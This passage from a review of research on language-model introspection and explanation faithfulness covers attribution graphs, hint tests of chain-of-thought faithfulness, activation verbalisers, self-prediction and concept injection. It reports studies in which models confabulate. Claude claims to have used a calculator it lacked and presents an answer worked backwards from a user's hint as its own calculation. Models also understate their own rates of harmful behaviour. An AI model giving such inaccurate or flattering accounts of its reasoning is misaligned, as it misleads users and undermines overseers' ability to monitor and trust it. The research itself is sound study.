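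Interpreting the graphs still depends on people. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model grouped and named the features for about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups got a name that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the others were named for a symbol in the problem or for the model being about to write a number. These names did well on the usual tests of whether a label fits its features, but a researcher could not have told from the names alone whether Claude carried the 1.

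The evidence is good enough to conclude that Claude's explanation didn't describe the mechanism it used. It doesn't suggest that Claude was lying, because the researchers found no sign that it had the right explanation and withheld it. One wrong explanation also can't show that models know nothing about themselves. The question was also ambiguous, because it could be read as a request for a valid method. That is what a teacher wants when asking a pupil "How did you get that?", and carrying the 1 is a good answer.

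People can't describe this level of their own arithmetic either. Someone who remembers that 6 + 9 is 15 can't say how her brain retrieved the answer, and according to Ericsson and Simon's theory, she may have had no intermediate thought to report. But she could truthfully say that she just knew it. Claude instead described a step it seems not to have taken, so its explanation is more like a confabulation than like her inability to explain.

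### Whether the chain of thought mentions what mattered

Claude explained its sum after answering, whereas a chain of thought can help to produce the answer and so has a better chance of being accurate. Lindsey and colleagues found both accurate and inaccurate chains of thought in the same model. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the attribution graph showed it doing so. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation.

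In another version of the cosine problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude worked backwards from the 4 to find that the cosine would have to be 0.8, then presented 0.8 as its own calculation. Suppressing the features for 4 and for dividing by 5 made Claude less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. On the square root problem, Claude kept getting 8 whatever the user suggested.

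Researchers can run this test on any model, because changing a hint requires no access to the model's activations. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that biased hints could change models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions given to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hints 39% of the time.

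*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and found that the model acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the answers the hint had influenced, compared with about two in five in the earlier study. The later study used more explicit hints and counted more kinds of remark as an acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Such a rate therefore describes a model under a particular test. Similarly, Maier's participants might have mentioned the swinging cord more often if he had questioned them differently.

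An explanation that omits the hint is also not always inaccurate. If a model's answers vary between runs, it will sometimes switch to the hinted answer by chance, and then it is right not to mention the hint. An experimenter can estimate how often this happens by asking the same question several times without the hint.

DeepSeek-R1 is no longer a leading model, and results for newer ones are hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a review from November, found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether the chain of thought reflects a model's actual reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety framework reports. Mayne and colleagues, working outside the companies, have evaluated 18 frontier models,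 so a common test is feasible.

### Turning activations into text

Another approach is to translate a model's activations into English instead of relying on what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. If h is the original vector, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the pair's score is

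score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The pairs trained for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbaliser is a separately trained model, so its descriptions are not quite self-reports, but they can reveal something the model's own account leaves out. In one test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends in 91" outweighed those for "ends in 92".

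Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's output changes. Before writing the second line of a couplet, Claude appeared to be planning to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new rhymes were "mouse" and "house".

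However, the descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser generated the name of a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring words. They recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other methods.

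### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the reconstruction score itself. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description may be enough to reconstruct the right vector. The second part is a claim about what the activation does, but replacing it with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new wording changed the reconstruction. A description can therefore score well by identifying the activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does.

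A detective can find a man from the description "the one in the green coat, waiting for his brother" even if the man has no brother. To check whether he is waiting for his brother, she would have to see who turns up. Similarly, researchers can check what an activation does by changing it and observing the model's behaviour, as they did in the rabbit experiment. Šekrst and Geld accept that this experiment linked the activation to Claude's choice of rhyme, but they attribute that finding to the intervention rather than the reconstruction score.

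Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some evidence that the score depends on whether the claims in the descriptions are true. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all these claims concerned the text Claude was reading, not what Claude was doing with it. False claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if claims can raise the score by being close to the truth.

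Other studies partly support their argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar system, built by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training loop worked, "not that the descriptions are good". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained pairs in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the correct descriptions. The pairs developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own pairs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly.

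The studies disagree about whether training makes false details more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased in other companies' models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. So a description can help predict a model's behaviour while being wrong about much else. A different training method kept most of the usefulness and slowed the growth in false details.

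The objection is to using the reconstruction score as proof, and it doesn't mean the descriptions are usually wrong. In the rigged-tool case, a separate method confirmed the description. But Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers most want to use the descriptions where such confirmation is hardest to get, such as when checking whether a model privately suspects it is being tested. They also worry that regulators will treat the descriptions as testimony, partly because Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presented the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text".

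### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers have also tried to make models' own explanations more accurate, but larger models seem to do better even without special training. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own judgment of it would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their explanations overlapped more with the reasons people gave. A model could do this task by predicting which words would change most readers' judgment, without knowing anything about itself, so the experiment needed a control comparing the model with an outside observer.

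Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) included such a control in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to predict the results of experiments on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model predicted how Qwen's answer would change if researchers replaced some of its activations. In the other, the researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, and the model predicted whether and how Qwen's answer would change without it. They ran the experiments on Qwen to get the correct answers, then compared the trained Qwen with an untrained copy and with a Llama model given the same training.

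| Model making the predictions | Replaced activations, exactly right | Removed hint, exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Untrained Qwen predicted for only 8.6% of questions that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it would for about half. Training made a large difference, and Qwen predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did.

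Singh and colleagues argue that the advantage in studies like this comes from the models' architecture and isn't evidence of introspection. A model already uses its own kind of activation vectors, while another model has to learn to read them. Another experiment by Li and colleagues fits this objection. When models described the features of Llama 3.1 8B, the closely related Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9 out of 100. Its score rose to 74.1, close to the smaller model's 76.2, when the researchers first trained a translation between its activations and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

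The objection is weaker for the hint task, because both models read the same ordinary text. But Qwen may have done better there only because it already leaned towards the answer it would give without the hint. Its advantage would then come from a private fact, as with Nisbett and Wilson's man who hates back-slapping strangers, rather than from access to its own reasoning. A stricter control would show Llama many of Qwen's answers to similar questions before it predicts the next one.

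Training can also change the behaviour that a model is learning to explain. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, so it is trained to say that removing the hint would change its answer. After training, the model might answer B with or without the hint. If it still predicts a change, it has learned to describe how the original model behaved.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes to that behaviour. Its behaviour still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments that might flatter the user, and 63% for decisions about whether to refuse a request. Carlson and colleagues had seen something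 similar in people, whose reports changed when the experiment shifted their preferences. Without the penalty, Qwen3-8B's explanations fitted its original behaviour better than its new behaviour.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the explanations depended on the same internal states as the answers. They copied activations from one question to another and measured how each copy affected the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with about 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is better evidence of a shared dependence than accuracy alone, because the researchers changed the internal state and the explanation changed with the behaviour. However, the explanations covered only whether part of a prompt would change an answer, and a model could predict that correctly without being able to describe how it reached the answer.

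A model may also fail to use this knowledge when it explains a decision in its own words. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), training raised the correlation between the influences models predicted and the actual ones from near zero to over 0.66. But when asked to explain their decisions, the models struggled to mention factors they had correctly identified as influential. Similarly, many of Reilly and Doherty's students could recognise their judgment policies but stated them poorly. Improvement on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A developer who trains a model to predict the effect of a hint therefore still has to check whether its ordinary explanations mention the hint.

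## Models asked about their own tendencies and settings

A model's self-report is easiest to check when researchers know the right answer because they trained it into the model. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to have randomly chosen preferences, so the models could not guess them from common sense. The task resembles the one in which Morris and colleagues asked people how much size or kitchen quality had mattered when they chose a home.

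### Preferences learned from choices alone

The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The researchers gave each of 100 characters one kind of thing to choose between, such as flats for Macbeth and fridges for Thor. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100 for features of the options, so Macbeth might prefer low ceilings to high ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training text.

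Next, the models made 50 new choices on behalf of each character, which the researchers used to estimate the models' actual weights. The estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models could not work out the weights from their earlier choices because they could not see them.

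| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the third row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half the characters and tested it on the other half. For the last two rows, they used 100 new characters whose preferences they had never trained into the models.

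The first row shows that common sense can't explain the 0.54, but it could explain more of the results for the new characters. Nobody had given these characters random preferences, so the models probably chose as most people would expect, and training on reports may have taught the models to express those expectations as numbers. An observer control, in which a different model guesses the same weights, would help settle this.

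Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models did about as well as people choosing homes, who averaged 0.80. The two figures are not closely comparable, because each person's score came from their own nine weights, while the models' scores cover 500 weights belonging to 100 characters. A model could also score well without indicating how strong its preferences were. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, reporting only whether each one is positive or negative would score about 0.87 if every answer were right, and 0.54 if 81% were.

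### Choosing well before reporting well

OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's weights, so nobody outside the company can look inside the model for the source of these reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore repeated the experiment on open-weight models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They left each model's original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to its layers.

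Each character again had five random weights. As in the standard model of choices between homes, an option's value was the weighted sum of its attributes, each scaled from 0 at the bottom of its range to 1 at the top. Suppose Gregor Samsa, who chooses washing machines, gives noise a weight of −100 and price −40, and ignores everything else. A quiet, expensive machine at 0.2 for noise and 0.9 for price is worth −20 − 36, or −56. A louder, cheaper one at 0.6 and 0.1 is worth −60 − 4, or −64. He chooses the quiet one, and the adapter learns from that choice.

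The researchers calculated two correlations for each character. The choice score compares the weights estimated from the model's choices with the weights the researchers had tried to teach it. The report score compares those estimated weights with the weights the model reported, averaged over 24 reports. A model that had learned the wrong preferences but described them correctly would get a low choice score and a high report score.

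Between 1,000 and 3,000 steps of training, the choice score of the model with 32 billion parameters rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while its report score rose from about 0.25 to 0.83, even though the researchers had trained it only on choices. Someone testing whether the model could describe its preferences would therefore have reached a different conclusion depending on which checkpoint they used.

In this model, the skill came before the ability to report it. Psychologists have usually assumed that in people the ability to report comes first, although evidence from typists who learned the Dvorak keyboard casts some doubt on this.

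This order may not hold even for all models. Google's Gemma-4 models showed no such delay: either their two scores rose together or the report score stayed low. Qwen's early reports were much better when the researchers let it reason in writing before answering, though they tried this in only one training run. Written reasoning might have let the model imagine a few choices and infer its weights from them, much as some typists typed two letters before saying where the keys were.

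Smaller models learned to choose about as well as the large one, with choice scores near 0.9, but in the main comparison none of them learned to report accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had negative report scores, which means that their reports tended to contradict their choices. For example, a model that chose quiet washing machines might report that it liked noise. Reports unrelated to the choices would score zero. Because the preferences were random, a consistently negative score suggests that the reports depended on the preferences in some way. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

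### Where the model stores a preference

Within one forward pass, an early layer can't use anything that a later layer computes. If a model starts putting its preferences into words at layer 40, for example, a preference that first appears at layer 50 can still affect the model's choice but comes too late to affect its report.

Two experiments support this kind of explanation. In the first, the researchers removed the 32-billion-parameter model's adapter one layer at a time. The scores changed five or six layers earlier at the later checkpoint than at the first, which suggests that training moved the preferences towards the start of the network.

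In the second experiment, they controlled where a 40-layer model with 14 billion parameters could store its preferences. The model could not report accurately after they trained all its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports were markedly better and it still chose well. When they trained only later layers, its report scores were near zero or negative. This is better evidence than the first experiment because the researchers changed the location themselves and the reports changed with it. The negative scores may come from preferences being stored too late. The researchers don't know why training moves preferences to earlier layers.

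If accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as choices do, reporting and choosing should use many of the same parts of the network. To test this, the researchers trained 32 pairs of smaller adapters. In each pair, both adapters learned the same new character from the same data, but one was added to the early checkpoint and the other to the late one. Every adapter in the comparison chose well, but report scores were below 0.3 for those on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 for those on the late one.

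The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two sets of contributions were. This measure, which they call attribution similarity, is 1 if both tasks rely on the same parts in the same proportions and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

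The researchers then switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and tested it on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect. This supports the idea that their reports and choices share a cause.

Researchers could measure attribution similarity without understanding a model's reports, so it might be useful where nobody can check what a model says. But the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped, so a low score is weak evidence against any single model. More seriously, all the accurate reporters used the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones used the early checkpoint, so the difference in similarity might come from something else that changed between checkpoints. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing 100 characters within the early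 checkpoint. Similarity tended to be higher for characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.20, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero.

### Recalling a fact or observing a process

Training a model on Macbeth's choices might also leave it with a stored fact, such as that Macbeth likes low ceilings, which it could repeat without observing how it chooses. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, argue that this problem affects most experiments of this type, including their own. An intervention can change a model's behaviour and its report separately, so the report can be right without depending on the behaviour.

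One of their examples is an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to take risks. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although nothing in their training data described them that way. Betley and colleagues could not tell whether the tendency caused the description or whether both were "two different effects of the same training data". If both were effects of the training data, a model that stopped taking risks would still describe itself as risk-seeking.

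Some results count against the crudest version of this objection, that a model just repeats what it saw in training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examined models that had learned broad bad habits from narrow examples. Some of their reports described the general habit, such as giving false information, rather than a particular falsehood, such as that the moon is made of cheese. The models did show these habits on subjects outside their training examples. However, training could have produced the general habit and the description of it separately.

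The shared parts that Atkinson and colleagues found are better evidence that reports and choices have a common source. But that source could be a stored fact. Like the woman who already knows that she hates small homes, a model could use such a fact both to choose and to explain its choice. Its explanation would be based on something that guides its choices, even if it had not observed itself choosing. To test whether a model observes its own choices, researchers would have to change how it combines the attributes without changing its stored preferences, and then check whether its report changed.

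A stored fact is good enough for many purposes, such as predicting which flat a model will recommend, as long as the fact still matches the model's choices. Morris and Plunkett worry about unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a correct fact for every one.

### Predicting one's own answers

Another test is to ask a model what it would do and compare its prediction with another model's prediction of the same behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about a property of the answer they would give to a question, such as its second letter or whether it would be an even number. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning. They did badly at first, so the researchers trained them on thousands of examples of their own behaviour. The researchers also trained other models on the same examples, then tested all the models on new kinds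 of question.

After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour. Each model predicted itself more accurately than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the advantage.

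The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. Its predictions therefore did not come entirely from stored facts about its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long answers, such as the name of a story's main character, since they could hardly work these out in one forward pass. Self-simulation gives a model information about what it would answer, but not about why it would give that answer.

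The advantage might also come from similarity. Lindsey describes other researchers' finding that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that after accounting for this similarity, a model has no extra advantage in predicting itself. Lindsey thinks that models do have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but that these experiments don't show that they are aware of their own processing.

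The advantage disappears on some tasks. When Llama and GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would change its answer after being challenged, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate (76.5% against 74.5%). Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested a wider range of behaviour by finding odd responses to ordinary prompts and editing the prompts to see what caused them. One model misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because its inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

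*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found an advantage for Qwen3-8B on questions with hints, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found one when models explained their answers in words. In the second paper, a model's own explanation helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage may have come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which did not reason in writing first, had an advantage too. Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does therefore seems to depend heavily on the question.

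### Tendencies that show up only across many situations

Developers would also like to ask models about broader tendencies, such as how often they give in to pressure or misuse a tool. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether the answers are informative by comparing how 12 model versions predicted they would behave on nine evaluations with how they did behave. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, using questions from various subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of zero in every subject, but its actual rate varied.

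| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
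| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions made the models' predictions more accurate, but being asked about themselves did not. Given the same record of the target model's past behaviour, an outside model predicted the target's behaviour better than the target did. The models seem to have been describing how AI assistants usually behave.

When they had only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Carlson and colleagues found a similar self-flattering bias in people whose motives fell short of their own standards. A model's statement that it would not do something harmful is therefore little reassurance.

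The frontier models in the study, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. Self-knowledge can't help much where models all behave alike, and the models found nearly the same subjects hard. But they differed a great deal in how they followed policies as agents, and still predicted their own behavior there poorly.

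These results look much worse than those for trained preferences, and Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible reason. A preference for quiet washing machines can affect every choice between washing machines, so it has to be present in the forward pass that makes the choice. How often a model gives in to pressure is a fact about many conversations, and no single forward pass has to represent it. A person asked the same question could try to remember some occasions. A model could do something similar if it could search a record of its past behaviour, but anyone else who read the record could do the same.

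### Temperature and what counts as introspection

A model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, is easier to check than its tendencies because the experimenter sets it. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. It did better when they first asked it to write a sentence about elephants. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and judged its temperature low. At a high temperature, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and judged its temperature high. They gave these as examples and did not measure how often Gemini was right.

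They count the correct answers as introspection under a definition they call lightweight, because it requires an accurate report with the right cause but not direct or privileged access to the internal state. They chose it partly because people may also learn about their own minds by interpreting their own behaviour. If so, a stricter definition might exclude much of what we call introspection in people.

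In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this definition is too weak. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever caused it, but he has not introspected.

They propose a stricter rule. A process counts as introspection only if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any method that a third party with no special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The system's report can be imperfect, as long as it is more reliable than the outsider's.

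To test models against this rule, they told four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures in the game *World of Warcraft*), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. They were evidently judging by the style of the sentence, much as phoneticians may have judged the position of the tongue from the sound of the vowel.

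Their finding that other models judge a model's temperature as accurately as the model itself does comes from a second experiment, in which none of them did better than chance. This makes it weaker evidence against privileged access than it may seem. The requests for factual or crazy sentences probably hid most of the effect of temperature from all the models. The models were also newer than the Gemini version that Comșa and Shanahan chose because its writing varied more with temperature. The experiment does show that Comșa and Shanahan's examples are not enough to establish that models can report their temperature reliably.

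The equal-cost rule suits people who want to know whether asking a model is worthwhile. Oddly, though, it means that a model could stop counting as introspective without changing, just because someone invented a more efficient way to read its internal states. This matters little to a developer, who could then use that method.

Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports to find out what a model said about a character's trained preferences, but needed only 16 choices to estimate the preferences themselves. An outsider could pose those 16 choices with less computation and get a more reliable answer, so under this rule the averaged reports would not count as introspection. Surprisingly, a single report might count if it were nearly as accurate as the average, because an outsider using about the same computation could see only one or two choices, too few to work out five weights.

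## Models asked about internal states that researchers measured or planted

A model can learn lasting facts about its preferences, but it can't learn in advance what its activations will be at a particular moment in a conversation. Researchers have therefore also tested models on these passing states. Some measure a state and ask the model to predict the measurement. Others plant a state, so they know what it is before they ask the model about it.

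### Injecting a concept

Concept injection, which Lindsey used with the text in capital letters, is the best-known way of planting a state. For a word such as "bread", Lindsey took Claude's activations at one layer after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words. If v is the resulting vector and h is the model's activations at that layer in a later conversation, the injection replaces h with

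h + αv

where α sets the strength.

In the later conversation, a researcher explains that he can inject "thoughts" into Claude's network and will do so on half the trials. He then asks whether Claude detects one and what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the answer. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if Claude answered coherently, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning it. Without the requirement about order, a model could pass by writing "bread" for no apparent reason, noticing the odd word in its own text, and concluding that someone had interfered.

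Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. Reporting only the best setting somewhat overstates the success rate, but luck can't easily explain the result, because the models also had to name the right word.

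Claude failed most trials. It often didn't report weak injections, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept or write nonsense. After researchers injected "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. After another injection, it wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a denial, said this was odd and changed its answer to yes.

Lindsey checked two less interesting explanations. If injections made Claude more likely to say yes in general, it should also have said yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, but it did not. Alternatively, an injection might have made Claude more likely to talk about bread, and saying yes gave it a chance to do so. Lindsey therefore told Claude that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%.

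### Lindsey's four conditions

Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective awareness. Two are accuracy and grounding. The others are:

- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, and not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the network registers the fact that it is in the state before it puts the state into words.

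Gemini's estimates of its temperature lack internality, because they relied on its own text.

Metacognitive representation is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model to say "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The answer is accurate and has the right internal cause, but the network could have produced it without first recognising the state. Lindsey therefore asked whether Claude detected a thought at all, because making the model more likely to say "love" does not by itself make it answer "yes".

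Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which speakers heard their own voice say a word they had not said. Claude was asked to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as its own, and in the published examples it made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the vector after the word had appeared did not have this effect. Claude therefore judged whether it had meant the word partly from its earlier activations, and not only from the text.

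### Labels the input gives away

Researchers who measure a state instead of planting one have to make sure the model can't get the answer from the text. In a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read short descriptions of actions, some of them immoral. The researchers calculated a score from its activations on each description and divided the scores into two groups. They then showed the model some descriptions labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. Models did this considerably better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

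Singh and colleagues found that a model could predict the labels from the text alone. Some of the scores came from a classifier that Ji-An and colleagues had trained to separate immoral acts from innocent ones, so a model could get most labels right just by judging the acts. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier, its scores no longer matched the meaning of the descriptions, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. Other scores came from the direction in which the activations varied most. A simple classifier that saw only the vectors for the input words, before the network had processed them, predicted these labels at least as well as Llama did.

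They found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their activations represented the true answer and how strongly they represented the false one. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% for the false one. Classifiers given only the two names, such as Paris and Rome, scored 55% and 48%.

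The classifiers' higher scores show that the answers were available from the input, which a test of privileged access has to rule out. The scores do not show that the classifiers were better at the task, because they learned from about 450 examples and the models had seen only 30. The shuffled labels are harder to interpret because they define an arbitrary combination of activations. A model might be unable to report that combination, just as we would not expect a person to report the combined activity of a thousand randomly chosen nerve cells, and still have access to states it uses.

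### An injection or a strange prompt

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues accept that it meets their first requirement for introspection, privileged access. But in Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true on the same trials, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual.

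To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every response. The table shows how often three models said a thought had been injected.

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
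| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B also often mistook the prompt for an injection. Qwen2.5 72B was the only model that rarely made this mistake, but it never detected a real injection.

These models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. A model that had just read a prompt saying that nothing matters except sushi might reasonably choose the first answer. Singh and colleagues therefore ran the test again with a third answer, that the prompt had been manipulated. The models still could not reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts. With one version of the question, Llama 3.1 70B identified real injections correctly 40% of the time and attributed them to prompt manipulation 38% of the time. It called manipulated prompts injections only 17% of the time, so its answers carried some information about what had happened.

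The layers they used may have made the test harder. They tried injecting at many layers and reported the ones where each model detected injections best. For the four models that showed any effect, these were all between layers 2 and 8. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and Lindsey's best results came from much deeper in the network. Activations in layers 2 to 8 are still close to the input words, so an injection there may have much the same effect as changing the prompt.

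Passing this test would not show that a model meets Singh and colleagues' second requirement, second-order computation, in which one process represents another. Using its own activations isn't enough, because every layer does that. For example, a model that judges whether a film review is favourable relies on its internal representation of the review, but this isn't usually called introspection. Singh and colleagues would be more impressed by a detector that responded to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model used, for instance, to decide when to hedge. A model could also monitor its states but fail the test because it didn't know where they came from.

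### Detecting an injection without identifying it

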